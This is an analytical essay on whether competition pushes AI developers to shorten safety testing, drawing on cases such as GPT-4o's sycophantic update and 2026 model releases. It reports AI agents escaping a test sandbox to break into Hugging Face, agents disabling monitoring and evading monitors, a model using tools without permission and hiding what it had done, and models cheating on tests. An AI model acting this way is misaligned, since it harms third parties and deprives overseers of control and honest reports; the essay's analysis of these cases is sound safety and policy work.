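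Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on long-term risks, resigned days after the launch of GPT-4o and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a former research engineer, had left in February and described a pattern of rushed safety work to meet shipping dates. His complaint must be about earlier products, since he left before GPT-4o came out, and Leike's disagreement with the company's leaders was broader than one launch. Still, losing the people most likely to object to a deadline could make it harder for OpenAI to resist the next one.

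In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had moved GPT-4o's launch forward to beat Google and squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week. OpenAI denies responsibility for the death. Even if a court accepts the claim about the schedule, it is hard to show that the shorter testing contributed to the death. The preparedness tests checked whether the model would help with weapons and cyberattacks, so three more months of them might have found nothing relevant to a distressed teenager. Using that time to test long, emotional conversations might have uncovered relevant problems.

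### Safety documents that come late

OpenAI published the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) on 8 August, 87 days after the model's launch. If GPT‑4o's lead over its rivals lasted 16 weeks, as in the earlier examples, customers had this document for only the last three and a half weeks of it.

Other developers have also released models without a model card or system card at launch. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. In April 2025, OpenAI put GPT-4.1 on sale through its API without a system card, saying the model didn't need one because it wasn't a frontier model.

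A developer that ran all its tests may still publish the card late, because writing up results for the public takes time and it may reasonably prefer to fix faults first. But until the card appears, customers can't tell whether the developer tested thoroughly or released the model before it had finished testing. Requiring developers to publish the card on launch day would easily remove that doubt, because they can't publish results they don't have. Testers could also cite the rule when arguing against a deadline, regardless of how worried they were.

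GPT-4.1 raises a different problem. If developers publish cards only for frontier models, and decide for themselves which models count as frontier, the cheaper models that businesses use most may not have one.

### The update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o a few days after releasing it. The update had made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger or encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually detailed account of how a developer approved a faulty model.

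OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The update added a signal based on whether ChatGPT users had clicked a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

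Some made-up numbers show how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If w is the weight on approval, the totals are:

- honest: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w
- flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w

The honest answer scores higher overall as long as w is below one third. Above that, training pushes the model towards flattery, even though nobody has told it to flatter and the main signal still rewards honesty more.

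OpenAI then reviewed the update. Its automated tests generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its release process had no test for it. OpenAI chose to go with the favourable data over the testers' impressions, which it later described as "the wrong call".

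The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that a rival's launch forced the decision. More testing of the same kind would probably have made things worse, because it would have measured the wrong thing more precisely. If 52% of users preferred the flattering version, a comparison by 1,000 users might look like a tie, since the margin of error is about three points. With 10,000 users the margin would be about one point, and the company would be confident that people liked the update.

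Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to give automated tests and A/B data more weight than the judgment of people who had tried the model. OpenAI seems to agree. It promised to add sycophancy tests, to block launches over problems such as deception and unreliability even when the metrics look good, and to announce small updates as well as large ones. These changes don't require much more time, although giving testers the power to stop a launch will sometimes cause delays.

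Competition may still have played a part by shaping what OpenAI was trying to achieve. A company that competes for users has a reason to train on their approval, and in this case their approval was the problem. OpenAI's case more closely resembles the garages that pass dirty cars than a developer that skips a test. It also counts against the view that customers protect quality, because the customers in the trial preferred the worse product.

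OpenAI mentions no lost customers or revenue in its account. The company caught the fault within two days of the full rollout because real users exposed it quickly, which supports Nadella's point about the limits of lab testing. But those users had not agreed to test anything, and some of them were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

### A model replaced after seven days

GPT-6 Sol came out on 22 September 2026, about an hour after Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Willison, writing the same day, was struck by its competitive price. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol a week later. Woolf called the earlier model a "dud" in performance.

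Test results were less negative. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6.1 Sol scored four points higher on its index than GPT-6 Sol and five points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Sol was therefore one point better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it replaced, and it cost 47% less per task ($1.05 against $1.99). It gave customers about the same quality for less money, though those who expected a new generation to be much more capable had reason to be disappointed.

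| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index score, compared with GPT-6 Sol | −1 | 0 | +4 |
| Cost per task at the highest setting | $1.99 | $1.05 | $0.72 |
| Hallucination rate | – | 60% | 54% |

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know, among the questions it fails to answer correctly. The replacement's rate was 54%, which is still unreliable. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol with Astra-like performance on a budget* (Schenck, 2026) also reports that the replacement made fewer factual errors than GPT-6 Sol.

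It is unclear whether OpenAI rushed GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI must have prepared the model before Opus 5.5 appeared, because the hour between the two releases was too short to react to a rival. It might have chosen the day to answer Anthropic, or to follow Grok 4.7, which had come out the day before. The replacement, GPT-6.1 Sol, must also have been well advanced by then, because an improvement of this size takes more than a week to train and test. OpenAI probably knew that a better model was close and decided to sell the weaker one anyway. *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* calls the new model an upgrade, and its launch coincided with OpenAI's developer conference, whose date had presumably been fixed long before.

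If OpenAI rushed this release, more testing wouldn't have changed much. Benchmarks are quick to run, and OpenAI could have found GPT-6 Sol's weak score before launch. Waiting a week would have spared customers some trouble, though the direct cost to them was small. Checking the replacement on 3,800 tasks like the earlier example request would have cost a business about $205, plus its engineers' time. There was no known harm to outsiders, and OpenAI kept the list price for new input and output the same while halving the price of cached tokens.

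The case is better evidence about the pace of the market than about safety. It shows that a developer loses little by releasing a disappointing model if it can release a replacement within days. In the same week, OpenAI cancelled a larger model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its behaviour, so it was not releasing every model it had.

### From six months to a few days

Outside testers had up to six months to examine GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that staff and outside groups were getting "just days" to test OpenAI's latest models. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) summarises the report, which relied on eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models. They said that o3, a reasoning model about to go on sale, would get less than a week of testing, and blamed competition, including from open-weight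 developers such as China's DeepSeek.

The six months spent testing GPT-4 look useful, because a week-long test might have missed some of the model's dangerous abilities. A person who had tested it said these came to light only two months into the work, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*.

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that by July 2026, some outside testers were getting days where they had once had weeks. They often had to share a single connection to the model, with a cap on requests. If five groups share 1,000 requests an hour and each run of a long agent task takes 500, each group can complete 48 runs in five full days. Even if the agent does nothing wrong in any of them, the true rate of misconduct could still be about 6%. Thirty days of testing would lower that limit to about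 1%, but at that rate a model that customers run millions of times would still misbehave in tens of thousands of runs.

Good tests have also become more expensive to build. The head of one testing firm told Axios that a harder hacking test would need unpublished software vulnerabilities, which sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each. Twenty of them would cost $1–2 million, before the cost of running the test. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation group METR, pointed out that developers give access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. A tester who complains publicly about having too little time may not get access to the next model. Press reports may therefore understate the problem, although unhappy testers are also more likely than satisfied ones to talk to reporters.

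These reports don't form a proper series. GPT-4's six months are the upper end for one model, the 2025 figure comes from people who were alarmed, and the 2026 one covers only some testers. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published a month before the Axios article, says the company spent "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses in that model's safeguards and strengthening them. Outsiders could still have had only days, because their access to the model is separate from the company's own work on its safeguards. A buyer has more reason to trust findings from people the developer doesn't employ.

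Testing windows have also shortened partly because each new model differs less from the last. OpenAI released seven models between 3 September and 17 November 2026, about one every 11 days. At that rate, if each had needed six months of testing, about 17 would have been in testing at once. When a new model differs only slightly from one that testers already know, repeating all the tests may be a poor use of their time. But a developer can't know beforehand that the difference is slight, and OpenAI had expected the flattering update to be subtle.

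### Can automation replace the lost months?

OpenAI told the Financial Times that it could test faster because it had automated some of its tests. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The argument about automation is plausible, since a computer can send a model 100,000 dangerous questions overnight, which people in 2022 could not do.

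How much automation would it take? Suppose testers have a constant chance each day of finding a particular dangerous ability, and need 60 days on average, roughly as with GPT-4. Their chance of finding it within t days is:

1 − e^(−t/60)

That gives a 95% chance of finding the problem in 180 days and an 8% chance in five. If automation makes the search ten times faster, the five-day chance rises to 57%. To match the original six months, the search must be 36 times faster. That is possible when a program can check the answers, but less likely when a tester has to notice something nobody had thought to look for. The flattering update had passed the automated tests when it came out, two weeks after OpenAI gave this reply.

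The same calculation suggests that calendar time matters less than total effort. Ten teams working for six days may do as much as one team working for 60, if they don't all try the same things. But some work is hard to divide. People need time to think about a strange result, and a developer needs time to retrain the model and test it again.

OpenAI could check its claim in at least two ways. The more direct way is to train 20 hidden faults into copies of a model, then compare how many the automated tests find in a week with how many experts find in several months. Some of the faults would have to be ones the tests' designers didn't know about, or the comparison would only measure how well the tests catch faults their designers had in mind.

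Another check uses real releases. For each model, the developer would count the serious faults it found before launch and those that users found in the three months afterwards. If it found 40 before and users found 10 after, 20% of the 50 faults got through. If automation fully makes up for lost time, that share shouldn't rise as testing periods get shorter. More users will find more faults, so the count would need to allow for how much people used each model. Outside evaluators would also need to see the records, because a company could improve its score by classing fewer faults as serious.

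Without evidence of this kind, the number of days spent testing is a rough but useful warning sign. If testing time falls sharply, the developer should have to show that testing didn't get worse, even though the fall alone doesn't prove that it did.

### What customers did after the Hugging Face attack

The costs of most of these failures look small next to the value of an early launch. The break-in at Hugging Face is a better test of whether customers punish a developer for endangering others because, unlike those failures, it involved proven, large-scale harm to another company.

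OpenAI announced the attack on Hugging Face on 21 July 2026. Its agents had escaped from an isolated testing environment, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to reach Hugging Face's servers, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Six days later, OpenRouter's summer sale began, and use of GPT-5.6 Sol rose 11% even though it stayed at full price. The attack may have cost OpenAI some sales, since Sol was a new model that might have grown faster without the bad publicity, but it clearly didn't drive customers away in large numbers.

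Reputation theory predicts this. The attack harmed Hugging Face and happened during OpenAI's own testing, so a business using Sol to write software got the same service as before. A cautious customer might still have wondered whether the agent would misbehave on the customer's systems too. Banks may also have reacted differently from the app makers who use OpenRouter.

Stock market investors couldn't punish OpenAI either, because the public couldn't buy its shares. That will change if its planned share sale goes ahead. Bard's example suggests that investors will then react to failures and to any sign that the company is falling behind, so a listing could strengthen both the pressure to be careful and the pressure to release early.

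Character.AI, which offers chatbots as companions, shows that an AI company can lose nearly all its value. Futurism reported in October 2026 that the firm, once worth over $1 billion, had declared bankruptcy. It had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. In December, Character.AI announced that the winning bid for its platform was just over $32 million, about 3% of that earlier value. The lawsuits may not have been the only cause of the company's failure, since many start-ups fail for ordinary commercial reasons. Haste doesn't clearly explain the harm either. A companion is supposed to form a bond with its user, and more testing wouldn't have removed the danger of offering one to children unless the company had been willing to change the product.

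Bankruptcy is also a poor deterrent for a start-up that expects to fail anyway, since it may have little to lose by taking risks.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blamed the Hugging Face attack on a culture that puts "growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", and called the attack one of 80 known incidents. His accusation is the clearest official claim so far that speed caused a serious AI failure. Bonta's office began investigating after the attack and now calls it "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026).

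OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI developer has identified. The spokesperson also pointed to steps OpenAI has taken since July, including independent reports and stronger safeguards. If every developer has the same problem, OpenAI's conduct may be more typical, but haste could still be the cause, since a race to the bottom would affect the whole industry.

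The attack happened during testing, so it doesn't fit neatly into an account of rushed releases. More tests in the same environment would have given the agents more chances to escape. Work on containment and monitoring before the tests began might have prevented it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, argued after the break-in that release to the public is "no longer the important barrier for harm", since a capable, misaligned model can do damage during training or internal tests. If he is right, a rule that only lengthens the period before a launch will miss part of the risk. Chan told Axios that earlier testing, tighter isolation and monitoring all help, but that it's hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than its builders.

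California would need evidence about decisions inside OpenAI to show that haste was to blame. The best evidence would be a record that managers had rejected a proposal for a safer testing environment in order to save time. If OpenAI's engineers had not thought of the flaw the agents used, a slower schedule might have made no difference. The suit also mentions OpenAI's later disclosure that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. That suggests a wider weakness in OpenAI's controls but doesn't explain why it existed.

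*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, accuses OpenAI and Sam Altman of a different kind of fault, marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while hiding serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. If that is true, the company had the information and ignored it, as Microsoft may have done with Bing, and longer tests would have produced more warnings without making the company act on them.

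California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from those the state considers dangerous. Taking away the profits may not be enough to deter a company, because it keeps them whenever it isn't caught. In the earlier example, launching a week sooner was worth $16.5 million. If there is a 25% chance that a court will later take that sum, the company still expects to gain $12.4 million by hurrying. The penalty would have to be $66 million, four times the gain, to reduce the expected gain to zero.

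Courts are also slower than the market. California filed its suit 118 days after OpenAI announced the break-in, longer than the 16 weeks a leading model might stay in the lead, and a judgment could take years. OpenAI had released seven more models by the day after the filing. An order to change how it tests would probably worry OpenAI more than losing past profits, because it could slow every later model while rivals carried on as before.

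## When companies held a release back

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI delayed one flagship model, cancelled another and twice paused training, while its closest rival carried on. This would be hard to explain if fear of rivals made every developer release each model as soon as it could.

### Six weeks in the summer

The delays began with the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI announced on 21 July. OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let the work resume case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to sell. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company's new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

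One of those models was Astra, which had played no part in the break-in. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. It also told the White House that the release would be late, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

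Further tests confirmed the suspicion. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reports that Astra built a chain of exploits that took over a computer when its browser opened a single file. OpenAI held back its largest training run until 28 August, then restarted it. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 44 days after announcing the break-in.

OpenAI used the time for tighter isolation, more monitoring and further safety training. When OpenAI tested attempts to get round the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitoring the research runs took about 20% as much computing power as the runs themselves. OpenAI also monitors customers' sessions when Astra uses tools, which its *Safety overview* (2026) says comes at "significant compute cost". If that overhead were also 20%, a seller's gross margin of 44% would fall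 to 33%.

The safeguards also made the product less convenient. OpenAI warned that they would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long agent tasks unrelated to security. A ChatGPT user may be able to review the action and continue, but an API customer's task stops. OpenAI therefore accepted higher costs and some annoyed customers as well as a delay.

Some problems remained after the extra weeks. Astra was better than Sol at controlling what its written reasoning revealed, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI released it anyway, on the grounds that it broke safety restrictions less often than Sol.

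### The model that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September it confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it had dropped the plan. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) described this as a delay, while *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the company would not release the model. The next Astra version that OpenAI sold was GPT-6.2.

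Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which the company had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, on staying within its authority and on reporting what it had done. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, adds that it used outside tools and services without asking permission and tried to hide what it had and hadn't done.

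These faults would hurt the paying customer as well as others. An agent that hides its failures can be a worse buy than a less capable one that admits them. In an invented example, an older model fails at 20 jobs in 100 and admits 18 of the failures, while a newer one fails at only ten but admits five. If an admitted failure costs the customer $10 and a hidden one $200, failures cost $580 per 100 jobs with the older model and $1,050 with the newer one. With admitted failures still at $10, the newer model is worse value whenever a hidden failure costs more than about $43. OpenAI could therefore have had a purely commercial reason to cancel a model that was better at finishing work.

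The week before the cancellation, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. It said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. That same week it released GPT-6 Sol and Luna and cut prices, so it was still competing hard with its other models while holding back its strongest ones.

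GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November. It cheated less than any other model in Gray Swan's test, which suggests that OpenAI had dealt with much of the problem. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the new model took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but that in two tests it failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file.

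### What waiting cost

| What OpenAI held back | For how long | What Anthropic did meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Some training of models meant for release | Two weeks after the break-in | Kept its models on sale |
| Its largest training run | Until 28 August, or about five weeks | Announced on 14 August that it didn't need to pause |
| The release of GPT-6 Astra | Up to about four weeks after the 7 August warning | Cut the price of cached tokens for Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September |
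| GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled; GPT-6.2 came 17 to 47 days after the planned October launch | Released Claude Haiku 5.5 on 7 October and Fable 5.2 on 9 November |

OpenAI has not said publicly when it would otherwise have released GPT-6 Astra, so four weeks is a rough estimate of the delay. In the earlier example of a model with a 16-week lead, a four-week delay costs $66 million, a quarter of what the launch would have earned. Pausing a training run could cost more, because it may also delay later models.

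The usage data show no obvious loss from the summer delay. GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna won market share from other developers during OpenRouter's summer sale, while much of OpenAI's research was on hold. A company can evidently compete on price with its existing models while it tests the next one. GPT-6 Astra also scored slightly above Fable 5.1 on Epoch's index, so OpenAI had not fallen behind by waiting.

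Some of Anthropic's small gain among Ramp's customers between July and October may have come from OpenAI's delays, but Anthropic's share was already growing before them. The effect of the cancellation is harder to judge because OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol the next day, giving customers a new model with performance close to GPT-6 Astra's at a much lower price. These figures can't show how much more OpenAI would have sold if it had released both Astra models on time.

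The cases are therefore evidence against the simplest version of the race, in which competition prevents any company from delaying a release. They are much weaker evidence that a company could wait six months, or that it could wait if it had no other good models to sell in the meantime.

### Why OpenAI waited

OpenAI's wish to keep its customers explains the September cancellation fairly well. It had sold GPT-6 Astra on the promise of fewer retries and less rework, and customers would have compared the new version with its predecessor, which was more honest about its own actions. But pressure from customers doesn't make every developer this careful. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.7 a week before the cancellation, and the model cheated in half of its runs in Gray Swan's test.

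Customers' interests explain much less of the August delay. A model that is too good at breaking into computers mainly endangers people who aren't customers, and the filters against misuse get in the way of honest security researchers. But OpenAI also had its own systems to protect. A model with this ability runs inside the company's network for months before anyone can buy it, so OpenAI's systems could have been the first it broke into. That gives even a selfish company a reason to secure its training, though not necessarily to protect everyone else after the release.

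Officials had also shown that they would intervene. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and restrict access to it. A forced suspension is probably worse for a company than a delay it chooses, because customers lose a product they already use. OpenAI (2026) had also published a framework in May linking its safety practices to California's AI law and the EU's code of practice, so ignoring its own warning about Astra might have caused legal trouble. California's attorney general began investigating after the break-in and later sued.

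The timing of the cancellation fits this explanation, since AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. But OpenAI's developer conference, where it might have announced GPT-6.1 Astra, was the same day as that meeting, so the company had to decide by then whether to sell the model, whatever the government thought.

OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. A scandal just before a share sale could be very expensive, but so could a gap in the release schedule. Anthropic faced the same investors and the same government, yet it concluded on 14 August that it didn't need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. The share sales and the government therefore can't fully explain why OpenAI stopped. Anthropic's own models had gained unauthorised access to other systems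 during tests, after the company accidentally gave them an internet connection, but Anthropic had not had an incident on the scale of the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI may have paused because of its staff. Several senior safety people had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, who had defended the company's fast testing in 2025. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused. Beaumont also attributes the September decision to OpenAI researchers' concerns. Three days after Astra's release, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

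Other evidence suggests that the safety staff had less influence. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had in July disbanded the team that assesses catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Protest doesn't always slow a company down. The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two weeks later.

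All of these pressures probably contributed, though outsiders can't measure how much. A pure concern for safety may have contributed too. Sam Altman told reporters that the Hugging Face attack was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". But a company that calls its unreleased model dangerously powerful is also advertising it, so its statements alone can't establish why it held the model back.

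### Promises that depend on rivals

Both companies had published rules about when they would hold a model back, and both had made some of those rules depend on what competitors do.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that OpenAI could adjust the level of safeguards it requires if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

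The last condition limits the damage, because two companies with this clause can't keep undercutting each other's safeguards. But it lets the least careful developer determine how far the others may lower theirs. If safeguards were scored out of 100 and a rival released a model at 40, OpenAI could in principle go from 80 to 41.

The condition about overall risk should prevent a drop that large, but it gets easier to meet as rivals become more careless. If criminals can already use another company's model, a weaker filter on OpenAI's gives them little extra help. Suppose that other model creates a 10% yearly chance of a serious attack, and each additional developer that relaxes its safeguards adds half a percentage point. Five such developers would raise the chance to 12.5%, even though no single one of them changed it much.

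OpenAI did not invoke this clause in its August and September statements about Astra. It had more trouble with a stricter rule in the same document, which requires it to "halt further development" once a model reaches the Critical level, until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level, but in August it was still planning the update. It continued smaller-scale training under its new controls. Whether this broke the rule depends on whether those controls counted as the missing standard, and nobody outside the company had the authority to decide.

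Anthropic changed its policy more openly. It originally promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 it replaced this promise with two lists, one of measures it plans to take whatever other companies do and a more ambitious one for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says of the second list, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

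Anthropic argued that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful developers would lose the ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

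Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons besides competition: its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the federal government had done little about AI safety, and one company might be unable to meet the highest standards alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future standards loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but it rejected that as contrary to the spirit of the policy. It was better to openly withdraw a promise it might not be able to keep than to reinterpret it later.

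In an appendix, Anthropic still promises to delay as needed if it has, or will soon have, a model able to automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It would delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise holds "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic also aims to follow its industry-wide recommendations where it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

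In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where everyone's capability is public, the leading team takes more precautions the further ahead it is. Anthropic has in effect adopted this as its policy. The policy leaves out cases where two developers are close together and neither trusts the other, which is roughly where Anthropic and OpenAI were in 2026. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve any decision that relies heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous. These checks make that argument harder to abuse but don't require a pause.

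OpenAI's summer pause is one test of Anthropic's argument. OpenAI's main rival did not pause, yet OpenAI kept its customers and stayed at the frontier. This suggests that a developer can pause for a few weeks without losing customers or falling behind, even without any promise from its competitors. Anthropic's argument could still be right about longer pauses, which its original policy might eventually have required.

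### Asking for a way to slow down together

A week after OpenAI announced the break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures at its launch on 28 July, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison later counted 1,324. Its signatories, who included Pachocki and Dario Amodei, wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for setting a common pace. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now.

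The letter is good evidence that people inside these companies feel the pressure described in the racing models. It is weaker evidence that they would accept the consequences of slowing down, since signing it did not commit their employers to anything. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, accused technology companies of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Altman had said OpenAI helped shape the letter's wording.

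Amodei went further in the autumn. He called for a slowdown in September, with support from Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed a law for frontier developers with these parts:

- mandatory risk assessments and outside testing
- evaluators who work inside the companies
- government power to block risky training
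- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one

Amodei opposes a general pause. OpenAI has also moved towards supporting rules on training. On the day it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

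A company that wants to test longer would lose far less money if its rivals had to delay too. In the earlier example, a developer that launches a week late on its own loses $16.5 million, because its rival still overtakes it on the same date. If a rule delays the rival by a week too, the developer keeps its full 16-week lead and earns the same $264 million a week later. At a discount rate of 0.2% a week, that delay costs it about $0.5 million. A legal requirement would also spare competitors the risk of breaking antitrust law by agreeing among themselves to delay their products.

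The time could help testers find dangerous abilities. By the earlier calculation, an 8% chance of finding one in five days would rise to 63% in 60 days and 78% in 90. Evaluators inside the companies could also confirm that each developer was waiting, which appears necessary for restraint to last in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

However, Amodei's waiting period applies to using a model to build its successor, not to selling it. It would address dangers that arise inside the company, as at Hugging Face, but a developer could still rush a model to customers unless the law also required outside testers to finish before the launch. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing should mean taking enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, rather than a fixed delay. A developer could then launch a well-behaved model quickly but would have to repair a model like GPT-6.1 Astra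 first, however long that took.

### Would common rules protect the leaders?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the industry would shape the rules to its own advantage. The charge is plausible because much of the cost of compliance doesn't depend on a company's size. Assessments and audits costing $50 million a year would take less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but a quarter of the revenue of a start-up that earns $200 million. Rules could also stop smaller rivals from competing by taking risks that the leaders no longer want to take. That might improve safety but also raise prices.

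Lawmakers can limit this problem by applying the rules only to the most capable models. In its own policy, Anthropic recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance work. A waiting period for much stronger models would also be unlikely to protect incumbents, because it would mainly restrict the leaders and give followers time to catch up. The leaders would benefit more from expensive paperwork that applied to everyone, or from a seat on the body that sets the standards. OpenAI's opposition to state audits suggests that it does not expect every safety rule to help it.

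Foreign competition is a more serious problem. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause in September, saying "the Chinese won't pause". If a rule delays American developers but a Chinese company can still overtake them on the original date, each week of waiting in the example again costs $16.5 million. A domestic law would still help when the nearest competitor is also American, as it was for OpenAI and Anthropic throughout 2026. The letter's request for international tools matters more for longer delays, because a Chinese developer several months behind can't take the lead during a four-week test but might during a six-month one.
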